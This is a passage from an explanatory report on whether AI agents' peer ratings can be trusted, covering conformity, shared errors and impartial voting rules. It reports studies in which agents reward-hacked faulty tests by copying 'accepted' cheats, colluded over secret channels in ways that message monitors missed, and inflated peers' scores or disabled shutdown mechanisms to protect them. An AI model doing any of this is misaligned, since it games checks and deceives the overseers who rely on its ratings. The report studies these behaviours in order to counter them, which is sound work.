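It is also unclear whose votes these are. Citing the security firm Wiz, De Marzo and colleagues report that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts. They excluded the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded with around ten million comments, about half of all those stored. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of the stories that made the site famous. Another study, described in The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, found that upvotes and comments had no measurable effect on how agents behaved afterwards. However, that study looked at agents that received votes,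 not at whether voters follow the count.

An experiment that adds votes at random would settle more than collecting data on another million posts. If the site's operator gave one extra upvote to each of a randomly chosen set of new posts, any later difference between those posts and the rest could be attributed to that vote.

### Hiding counts, shuffling lists and reading more

Hiding the counts removes this kind of herding. In the music experiment, results were more than eight times as stable with the counts hidden as with the counts shown in a ranked list. But counts also help agents find good work. Van de Rijt suggests that this is partly why Music Lab corrected itself. The first participants had no guidance and missed many of the best songs, while later ones could use the counts to find better songs.

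An operator can keep some of that benefit by hiding the counts only at first. Suppose the first eleven agents vote on the program in secret, and the operator then publishes their votes and lets everyone else vote in the open. Later agents will mostly follow the early majority, but that majority now rests on eleven readings instead of two. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, the population settles on the right verdict about 93% of the time, compared with 75% when all votes are visible from the start. The delay doesn't help if the first eleven agents share a blind spot.

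Shuffling the list removes less information, since agents still see the counts. Hashemi and colleagues found that ranking the songs by popularity increased average divergence by 65% across all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a random order would remove about 40% of the divergence. But even with a random order, the agents diverged about nine times as much as people did.

Shuffling may do more for human raters than for agents. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites one experiment in which a song's position had twice the effect of social influence, and another in which ranking added more unpredictability than counts did. Position has little effect on most language models when the order is random, so shuffling may leave much of the problem in place with agents.

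Agents could also read more before they choose. The table shows what happened when Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick twelve songs instead of four, and the effect of a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random. All figures are for strong influence.

| Models and setting | Average divergence | Average difference in a song's share between worlds |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, four songs | 1.19 | 2.4 points |
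| All 13 models, twelve songs | 0.75 | 2.0 points |
| Eight non-reasoning models, temperature 1.0 | 1.62 | 2.9 points |
| Eight non-reasoning models, temperature 0.7 | 1.75 | 3.1 points |

Reading three times as many songs reduced divergence by 37%, about as much as shuffling the list would. The worlds still differed from one another almost as much as before. Lowering the temperature didn't help. Switching to a reasoning model had a larger effect than either change, but it didn't make self-correction reliable.

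The experiments did not test assigning songs to agents. Even agents that saw no counts chose songs by their titles, so a good song with a dull title could go unread. If an operator gave each of 720 agents four songs at random, every song would get about 60 readers without any extra reading. This works because there are only 48 songs. With 10,000 research notes and the same 2,880 readings, most notes would get no reader, and agents would need some other signal to decide which ones to open.

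## Whether agents agree for good reasons

Agents in the music experiment saw only counts. In a team, an agent often sees each colleague's answer, and sometimes a verdict on that colleague's work. If eleven agents then agree that a program works, their agreement may not be eleven independent pieces of evidence. The agents may have deferred to one another (sycophantic convergence), copied a method because an earlier "accepted" label seemed to permit it, or each read the program alone and made the same mistake.

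### Deferring to peers

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often give up a correct judgement when everyone else in their group gives the same wrong answer. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) ran a similar test on twelve models that can read images. In the simplest task, a model picks which of two colours matches a reference colour. The researchers used only images that the model always got right on its own, then told it that a number of other participants had already chosen the wrong colour.

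With most models, the error rate kept rising as the number of wrong answers grew to ten, and some models ended up wrong almost every time. People in such experiments level off at an error rate of 30–40% after three or four wrong answers. Bellina and colleagues also varied the circumstances:

- When a fifth of the other participants gave the right answer, the model conformed much less. When half did, the effect almost disappeared.
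- Harder tasks increased conformity, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for one model. How strongly a model favoured the right answer on its own made no consistent difference.
- Models followed judges, scientists and police officers more than unnamed participants, and followed children and chatbots less.
- Models followed their own group more than outsiders, by nearly 60% in some cases. Even an arbitrary label such as "Group X" had a marked effect.
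- Most models conformed more when told that the other participants would see their answer.

Dealing with other chatbots should make agents on a rating platform less deferential, but belonging to the same community and often voting in public should make them more deferential.

Public agreement can also hide private disagreement. In the group discussions of *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents went along with views they privately rejected. When later asked in private how many others disagreed, they underestimated the true figure of 80% by 14 to 38 percentage points.

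Judging colours is very different from reviewing research. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) used exam questions instead, with 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered alone. When it was right, the researchers told it that other models had chosen a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often it switched to that answer. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, GPQA has hard multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA asks for short facts without offering options.

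| What the model saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| A wrong majority and one peer with the right answer | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Unanimous wrong peers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Unanimous wrong peers who said they were certain | 19% | 48% | 58% |
| Unanimous wrong peers who gave a one-line reason | 25% | 55% | 74% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. But when Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that agents had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, agents still abandoned 15% of them on MMLU and 34% on GPQA when the whole group agreed on a wrong answer. Peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty, so a confident tone does not explain why agents switched.

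Models deferred most on subjects where they were least able to check the answer. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, average accuracy correlated with conformity at −0.92. Model size made no difference within the tested range of 14 to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers disagree about whether a lone dissenter helps. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that conformity increased with larger majorities, but also with a single dissenter. In one of its set-ups, though, the dissenter had given wrong answers in earlier rounds, which may explain the difference. The dissenter's answer also matters. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a dissenter with the right answer helped, but one with a different wrong answer from the majority's barely did.

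Some of the switching may not be social. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity in such benchmarks would appear without any speaker. A model might be drawn to any answer in its prompt. This makes little difference when counting votes, because the vote still depends on what the agent saw.

### The cost of standing firm

Deference can do harm because wrong peers cause more errors than correct peers fix, as Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) conclude in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Four small models answered 2,500 questions, saw answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong one. Unanimous correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%.

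The choice of baseline exaggerates this gap. In the split condition, three peers gave the right answer and three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder. In Hussain and Nielbo's data, correct peers fixed 60% of wrong MMLU answers, while wrong peers overturned only 23% of right ones.

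*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gives a better baseline because it also tested models without peers. On questions about common misconceptions, the models endorsed a false answer 14.2% of the time alone, 9.0% after correct peers and 32.6% after wrong ones. Wrong peers raised the error rate more than correct peers lowered it, mainly because the models had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. But correct peers removed 37% of the errors, while wrong peers turned only 21% of the other answers into errors.

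Telling agents to stand firm can also make them less likely to accept correction. Hussain and Nielbo measured *resistance*, how often a model keeps a right answer against wrong peers, and *receptivity*, how often it accepts a right answer after giving a wrong one. They tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity, including one they had designed to improve both measures. Every prompt that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. The strongest earlier method, which asks the model to reflect, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3.

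Whether the reflection prompt improves accuracy overall depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone, and its peers are unanimous and as likely to be right when the model is wrong as when it is right. With Hussain and Nielbo's average MMLU figures, the model ends up right 88% of the time after seeing correct peers and 52% after seeing wrong ones. The reflection prompt changes these figures to 83% and 58%. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if the peers are wrong more than about 45% of the time, and agents that unreliable are hardly worth consulting.

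Reasoning through the question first was the only method that improved both resistance, by 7 points, and receptivity, by 10. It did so only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer and so has its own evidence to weigh against the group's opinion. Neither measure changed significantly in subjects that depend on recall. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced useful changes as well as harmful ones. Their models were smaller, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and may have reached wrong answers more often when reasoning.

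An agent's own ability therefore affects how much it should defer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that considering only the source's reliability was not the best rule for any of nine models. But even sensible deference makes a tally less informative. An agent that adopts a better-informed colleague's answer becomes more accurate, but its vote gives the operator no information beyond the colleague's vote.

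Deference can even make mistaken agents unanimous. In a study by Qu and colleagues, when all the peers gave the same wrong answer, models that had first given a different wrong answer switched to it 57% of the time, compared with about 20% when the peers were split or correct. An operator who saw the agents converge might mistake it for progress.

### How a wrong majority lasts

These experiments tested one model at a time against scripted peers. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) let populations of agents influence one another. Typically, 50 copies of a model each held one of two opinions, such as "globalism" or "nationalism". At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose which to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and didn't see its own previous opinion. The researchers tested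 nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. In almost all cases, an agent's chance of choosing A closely followed the formula

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference, which is positive if they lean towards A.

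Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided population, each agent chooses A 60% of the time. But if 95% of the population supports B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time, because the majority outweighs its preference. About 96% of agents then choose B, so the majority for B persists even though every agent leans towards A.

In the theory, such a majority can last if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

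√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, which corresponds to choosing A about 74% of the time in an evenly divided population. If agents prefer A more strongly than that, they eventually return to it from any starting point.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then started populations with 95% of agents on the side they normally rejected. The formula correctly identified which of these majorities lasted.

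They also added agents that never changed their minds. On one question about gender, 35 of these agents switched a population of 50 to the opposite opinion, and the population kept that opinion after they left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 of them had no lasting effect. So removing dishonest raters may not restore honest ratings. An operator might also have to discard the votes that other agents cast while those raters were present.

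This set-up gives the majority about as much influence as it could have. The agents saw no arguments or evidence, could reply only with an opinion, and did little or no reasoning. Many of the questions have no right answer, so "misaligned" means that a population supports the opinion it would reject if it started evenly divided. Agents that can run a program can judge by more than the majority's opinion, as could the models that reasoned through mathematics questions.

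### Taking approval as permission

Agents can also pick up a bad method from a colleague's work, especially if that work is marked as approved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

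Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong value, so a correct program always failed it. Agents were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent might write a program that returned the wrong value for that test's input.

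In team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so successful cheats were accepted and honest work was rejected. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the table shows how often it cheated. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them may have other causes.

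| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| That sentence and a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 96% |
| The sentence and the cheat, with no label | 88% |
| The cheat labelled "accepted", without the sentence | 81% |
| The accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
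| The cheat, with neither a label nor the sentence | 64% |
| The cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid saw similar reactions in other OpenAI models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% of the time instead of 17%.

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. With the automatic labels, most agents copied even a cheat marked "rejected". Accurate ratings of output can therefore fail to stop a bad method from spreading if the work stays visible. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

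Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, or that the record may show agents a method that works. The permission explanation fits the effect of the labels and of the sentence about acceptance, which raised cheating even when there was nothing to copy. Agents also often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. But they copied rejected and unlabelled cheats too, which fits the second explanation, and both could be true.

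A warning from an honest agent worked best before the system had approved anything. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record had almost no effect.

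Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating three rounds later was 12% instead of 30%.

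The habit didn't always carry over to new work. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it hadn't.

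Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an operator can't assume that one company's models will all behave the same way.

Cheating was the only way to pass the tests in all these problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating would presumably spread less where honest work can also succeed. Still, many agent communities keep accepted work as an example for later members. If Station's reviewer accepts a paper with a flawed method, and ten later papers cite it, use the same method and reach the same result, they don't count as ten independent confirmations because they share the flaw.

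### Making the same mistakes

Agents that never see one another's work can still be wrong together. In the earlier example, eleven independent raters, each right 70% of the time, produced a majority that was right 92% of the time. Now suppose that on half of all programs, some feature of the code leads all eleven to the same impression, which is right 70% of the time. On the other half they judge independently. The majority is then right

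0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 70% = 81%

of the time. More raters can't raise this above 85%, because they help only with the half they judge independently.

In this example, a unanimous verdict is only slightly more reliable than one rater's opinion. Independent raters would all agree only about 2% of the time, so unanimity nearly always comes from a shared impression, and it is right only 71% of the time. A vote of eight to three is right 99% of the time, because raters split only when they judge separately. Real errors are rarely all shared or all separate, so unanimity is usually stronger evidence than it is here.

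A common way to measure the overlap is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The eleven raters in the example have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, so they count as 1.8 independent votes. Adding more raters can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Measurements on language models give similarly low figures. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer was marked correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two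 similar tasks, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Using models from different companies doesn't stop them from agreeing on wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although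 at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of judges to choose the better of two responses. The table shows results on the same 400 pairs. The smaller open models had at most 9 billion parameters.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent votes | Accuracy of the majority |
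|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies made few errors, but shared them 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of leading and smaller models had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing them doubled the number of independent votes. The mixed panel's majority still wasn't the most accurate, because the smaller models were wrong so often. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were less accurate. The mixed panel did best there, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the leading three.

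### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also bias the scores that agents give one another, because a judge is likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged by comparing the two models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

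Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%. Barring agents from judging their own work or their own model family's work therefore doesn't fully remove the bias.

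Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that relies on its own answer can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong. Among research agents, the work most at risk of being underrated would be a correct result that most of the agents would have missed. These two studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges will make fewer mistakes. But both studies also found that more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike, so the bias may not disappear as models improve.

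### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among agents is still evidence that they are right. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and right on 90.9% of those, compared with about 63% of the rest. But nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right almost every time they were unanimous, so an operator who treated the agreement as nine independent opinions would have been far too confident.

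An operator can find out how much of an agreement comes from deference by recording each agent's answer before it sees any others. In the earlier example, two agents preferred program 7 until a third argued for program 3. The first answers would be two to one for program 7, but the final vote would be three to none for program 3. A change of mind is more credible if the agent can point to something new, such as a test that program 7 failed. If the agents who switched can't give such a reason, their first answers are better evidence than the final vote.

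First answers don't reveal shared mistakes. To find them, Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of questions with trusted answers, which shows how accurate each judge is and which judges tend to get the same questions wrong. The set can't be too small, because accurate judges make few mistakes to compare. Even with 400 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the leading models' error correlation of 0.56 ran from 0.42 to 0.68. The questions also need to resemble the real work, since the same judges may share more errors on one kind of task than on another.

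Agreement between different kinds of model is stronger evidence than agreement between copies of one, if each is reasonably accurate on the task. A useful panel might combine a leading model with a weaker one that makes different mistakes, and any disagreement between them would be a reason to check the work. This would catch some errors that three leading models would all miss, but not errors that the whole panel makes.

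## Whether agents rate honestly when the rating has consequences

Even a panel of capable and varied judges can give false ratings if the judges care about the outcome. Suppose the agents that wrote the ten programs also vote on which one to keep. An author might know that program 7 is the best and still vote against it. It may be trying to get its own program chosen. It may have promised its vote to the author of program 3 in return for praise of its own work. Or it may be protecting program 3's author, which the team will shut down if program 3 does badly.

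An operator might discourage rivalry and favour-trading by changing the rewards for false ratings. But an agent that rates falsely to protect another may gain nothing from it, so changing the rewards may have no effect.

### Rivalry and retaliation among people

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) tested how competition affects reviewers. Participants made artworks, and their peers' reviews determined which ones were exhibited. In The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, one of the researchers says the game had 144 participants and describes it as a simplified version of scientific publishing.

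Competition made the artworks more diverse, but it also made reviews less fair and reviewers less likely to agree. Times Higher Education reports that participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances. They rejected more work under competition, but the work they accepted was no better. Balietti thought this was probably because strategic reviewers had penalised some good artworks.

In a test by Zhou and colleagues, AI agents overstated their confidence to get selected. The agents could change only their own scores, so the test doesn't show whether they would also have marked down a competitor.

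Raters can also reward or punish one another. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other after a sale, and the site published each rating immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of traders left feedback. If buyers and sellers had decided independently whether to leave feedback, both would have left it in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%.

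Sellers often waited to see the buyer's rating before leaving their own. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. When both sides complained, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. A seller's negative rating came a median of 0.8 days after a negative one from the buyer, compared with 3.0 days after a positive one. Buyers therefore had good reason to withhold complaints. Where both sides left feedback, both ratings were positive in 98% of cases, but it is hard to know how many of those buyers were satisfied.

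Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies. eBay could hide each rating so that neither trader could respond to the other's, or let buyers add ratings that sellers could not answer. It chose the second. Both remedies carried a risk, because reciprocity also encouraged traders to report good transactions. Without it, the record might have contained too many complaints instead of too few.

Agents that review each other's papers could retaliate in the same way. An operator could prevent this by publishing both reviews at the same time, but that doesn't stop two agents from agreeing beforehand to praise each other.

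### Private deals between agents

To find out whether agents make such deals, researchers need to measure what a deal does to everyone else. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used tasks where the best possible result could be calculated, such as allocating software tickets, arranging hospital transfers and scheduling meetings. The agents exchanged messages over several rounds, then each chose its own actions. They didn't rate anyone, so the experiments are evidence about collusion in general.

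The main measure is *regret*, the gap between the reward the group earned and the most it could have earned. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing its action while the others kept theirs. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside a coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

Suppose five agents divide up some tickets. The best division is worth 20 points and theirs is worth 17, so the group's regret is 3. Two of the agents colluded, and each of them could have gained 0.5 points by choosing differently. Each of the other three could have gained 2, so the coalition advantage is 1.5 points.

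Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those from runs where all messages were public. They also had a language model read the messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models shifted toward collusion.

| Instructions to the pair | Coalition advantage rose | Collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 point |
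|---|---|---|
| Work for the whole group | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The result for pairs with ordinary instructions is weak evidence of collusion. If the secret channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise by chance for about half of the models, and 11 of 19 is only slightly more than half. A private channel also lets two agents coordinate more, which can help them without any bad intent. In one published message, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the extra communication.

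Agents told to favour themselves planned to collude much more openly. In a classroom task, one proposed playing a prank on the teacher with its partner's support, so that both could avoid the hard work of making posters. But agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They suggest the agents may have coordinated badly or had no action available that would have worked.

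Across the 19 models, the collusion scores for messages correlated weakly and negatively with the coalition advantage, at −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with selfish ones. An operator who only reads messages could therefore punish agents for a plan they never carried out and miss a pair that benefited without saying anything suspicious. On a rating platform, the operator could also check whether two agents rate each other higher than independent raters rate them.

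Several conditions affected how much a coalition could achieve:

- **Control of resources.** In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies were more reliable at getting what they wanted. When they set out to harm the whole group, regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the best possible result, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in normal runs.
- **Persuasion.** Presenting a bad choice as helpful advice was the most consistent way to benefit the coalition. Claiming authority or offering favours sometimes backfired, raising the coalition's own regret to more than two and a half times its usual level, because the colluders all went for the same task.
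- **Repetition.** When more agents repeated a false claim about a colleague's availability, others believed it more. The effect on the group's total reward was smaller.

Auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly. However, the researchers knew which agents belonged to the coalition, and an operator usually wouldn't. Most teams consisted of copies of one model. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* found signs that language models can also collude when they review one another's code.

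### Protecting another agent

A rater may give a false score even if nobody has offered it anything. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight leading models tasks that, if done faithfully, would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight acted to protect the other model in at least some runs, without being told to. One way they did this was to inflate a failing model's score enough to keep it above the shutdown threshold, as Kahn explains in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

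The models protected even uncooperative peers, but they protected peers with a record of good cooperation more often, at rates of up to 99%. That figure covers all kinds of protective behaviour, so it isn't the rate of false scores. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism 99.7% of the time.

The researchers set the scenarios at a fictional AI company and designed them so that an honest evaluation would have drastic consequences. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), some critics think the results may reflect this design, and that the models may have recognised the setting as a simulation. Others object to describing models as loyal. Yujin Potter replied that the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and doesn't imply a motive. That reply is fair, since an inflated score misleads an operator whatever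 caused it, but it doesn't address how often models would inflate scores in ordinary work, where a low mark rarely leads to a shutdown.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios but couldn't confirm its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the replication replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI. A general reluctance to harm whoever is being judged is therefore a more likely explanation than solidarity among AI systems.

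Not all models respond by cheating. Yang tested four models in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*. Some overrode the shutdown decision strategically, some refused on ethical grounds, and some complied fully. Kahn describes Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refusing tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown. An open refusal is much less harmful than a false score to an operator who needs accurate ratings, because another rater can take over.

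An operator could reduce the temptation to inflate scores by hiding what a score will lead to and who produced the work. Hiding the author should at least remove the extra protection for trusted peers. To test for inflation on a particular platform, the operator could give the same work to two groups of raters and tell only one group that a low score means shutdown. If that group gives higher scores, the consequences are affecting the ratings.

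### Rules that remove the gain from marking down rivals

An *impartial mechanism* is a selection rule under which an agent's ratings can't change its own chance of being selected. The simplest way to do this is to keep candidates and judges separate, as Research City does with its grant panel. Impartiality is harder to achieve when the candidates are the only raters available.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies a case where each agent votes for any number of the others and a rule selects a fixed number of winners. It measures the quality of a selection by the total votes its members receive. Choosing the agents with the most votes isn't impartial, because an agent can improve its chance of being selected by withholding votes from close rivals.

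A rule is impartial if an agent's votes can't affect whether that agent wins. No impartial rule can guarantee the winners even a small fixed fraction of the highest possible vote total unless it involves chance. For example, suppose there is one winner, agents A and B vote for each other, and nobody else votes. At least one of them must lose, say B. If B withdraws its vote for A, B still loses because the rule is impartial. But B now has the only vote, and the winner has none.

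Selecting more agents doesn't solve the problem, even if the rule leaves out only one. Suppose it must select two of three agents, and leaves out C when nobody votes. Now consider only votes for C:

1. A and B can each vote for C or not, which gives four cases. The rule selects two agents in each, so it fills eight places altogether.
2. In the three cases where C has a vote, the rule must select C, because the other two agents have no votes. That leaves five places for A and B.
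3. A's vote can't affect whether A is selected. For each choice B makes, the rule therefore selects A either in both cases or in neither, so A's total number of places is even. The same is true of B.
4. Two even numbers can't add up to five, so no such rule exists.

The proof works the same way for any number of agents, but it requires the rule to select an exact number. If the rule may select fewer agents than the maximum, Alon and colleagues found an impartial rule that uses no randomness and guarantees some fixed fraction.

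Their main solution is *random partition*. To choose one winner, the operator assigns each agent to one of two groups at random and tosses a coin to decide which group the winner will come from. Only votes from the other group count, so agents can't change their own chances of winning by how they vote.

Suppose A, C and D vote for B, B and F vote for E, and E votes for F. A random split puts A, B and E in one group and C, D and F in the other. If the coin toss decides that the winner comes from the first group, B gets two counted votes and E gets one, so B wins. If the winner comes from the second group, the only counted vote is E's vote for F, so F wins despite having just one vote in total.

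Over all possible groups and coin tosses, with ties broken at random, B wins about 40% of the time. The winner averages 2.0 votes, while B has 3 and an agent picked by lottery would average 1. In this example, impartiality therefore reduces the winner's votes by about a third on average.

The loss is larger when only one agent in a large population votes. The agent it votes for wins about a quarter of the time, because the coin has to favour that agent's group and the voter has to be in the other one. Alon and colleagues proved that this is the worst case, so the winner's expected vote count is always at least a quarter of the highest. When there are many winners, the operator can use more groups and choose some agents from each. With ten groups, only about a tenth of the votes fall within a group and have to be thrown out. As the number of winners grows, their expected total vote count approaches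 the highest possible total.

For a single winner, Alon and colleagues showed that no impartial lottery can guarantee more than half the highest vote count, and conjectured that a better rule would reach that limit. Felix Fischer, one of the team, and Max Klimm proved the conjecture in 2014 with a rule that considers agents in random order and keeps a provisional winner. It compares each new agent with that winner, using only the votes of agents already eliminated. This uses more of the votes than splitting the agents once into two groups.

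The same approach works for scored conference papers if every paper gets the same number of reviews. The conference could split authors into two groups and have each group review only the other's papers. But high scores measure quality only if reviewers read carefully, and an impartial rule gives them no reason to, because it removes the incentive to mark down competitors without rewarding accurate reviews.

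Impartiality also does little against favours and protection, because an agent's vote still affects others. Two agents can agree to vote for each other, and both improve their chances if they end up in different groups. Alon and colleagues proved that preventing such deals, even between only two agents, makes voting almost useless. With ten candidates and one winner, no rule that prevents them can guarantee more than a ninth of the highest vote count, while choosing by lottery guarantees a tenth.

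### Payments that make collusion unprofitable

Payments can discourage some of the deals that impartial rules allow, but under peer prediction a group can sometimes earn more by agreeing on false ratings than by rating honestly. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings (2007) looked for a way to prevent this by basing each payment on a comparison of the rating with several others.

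Their example is a plumber whose reputation suggests a 75% chance of good work. A customer who receives good work estimates an 87% chance that another customer will also receive good work, while a customer who receives bad work estimates a 39% chance. The table shows two payment schemes, in dollars, for four customers who rate the plumber. Under both, honesty pays at least $1 more than lying if the other customers are honest.

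| "Good" ratings from the other three | Scheme 1, pay for "good" | Scheme 1, pay for "bad" | Scheme 2, pay for "good" | Scheme 2, pay for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a tiny amount | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
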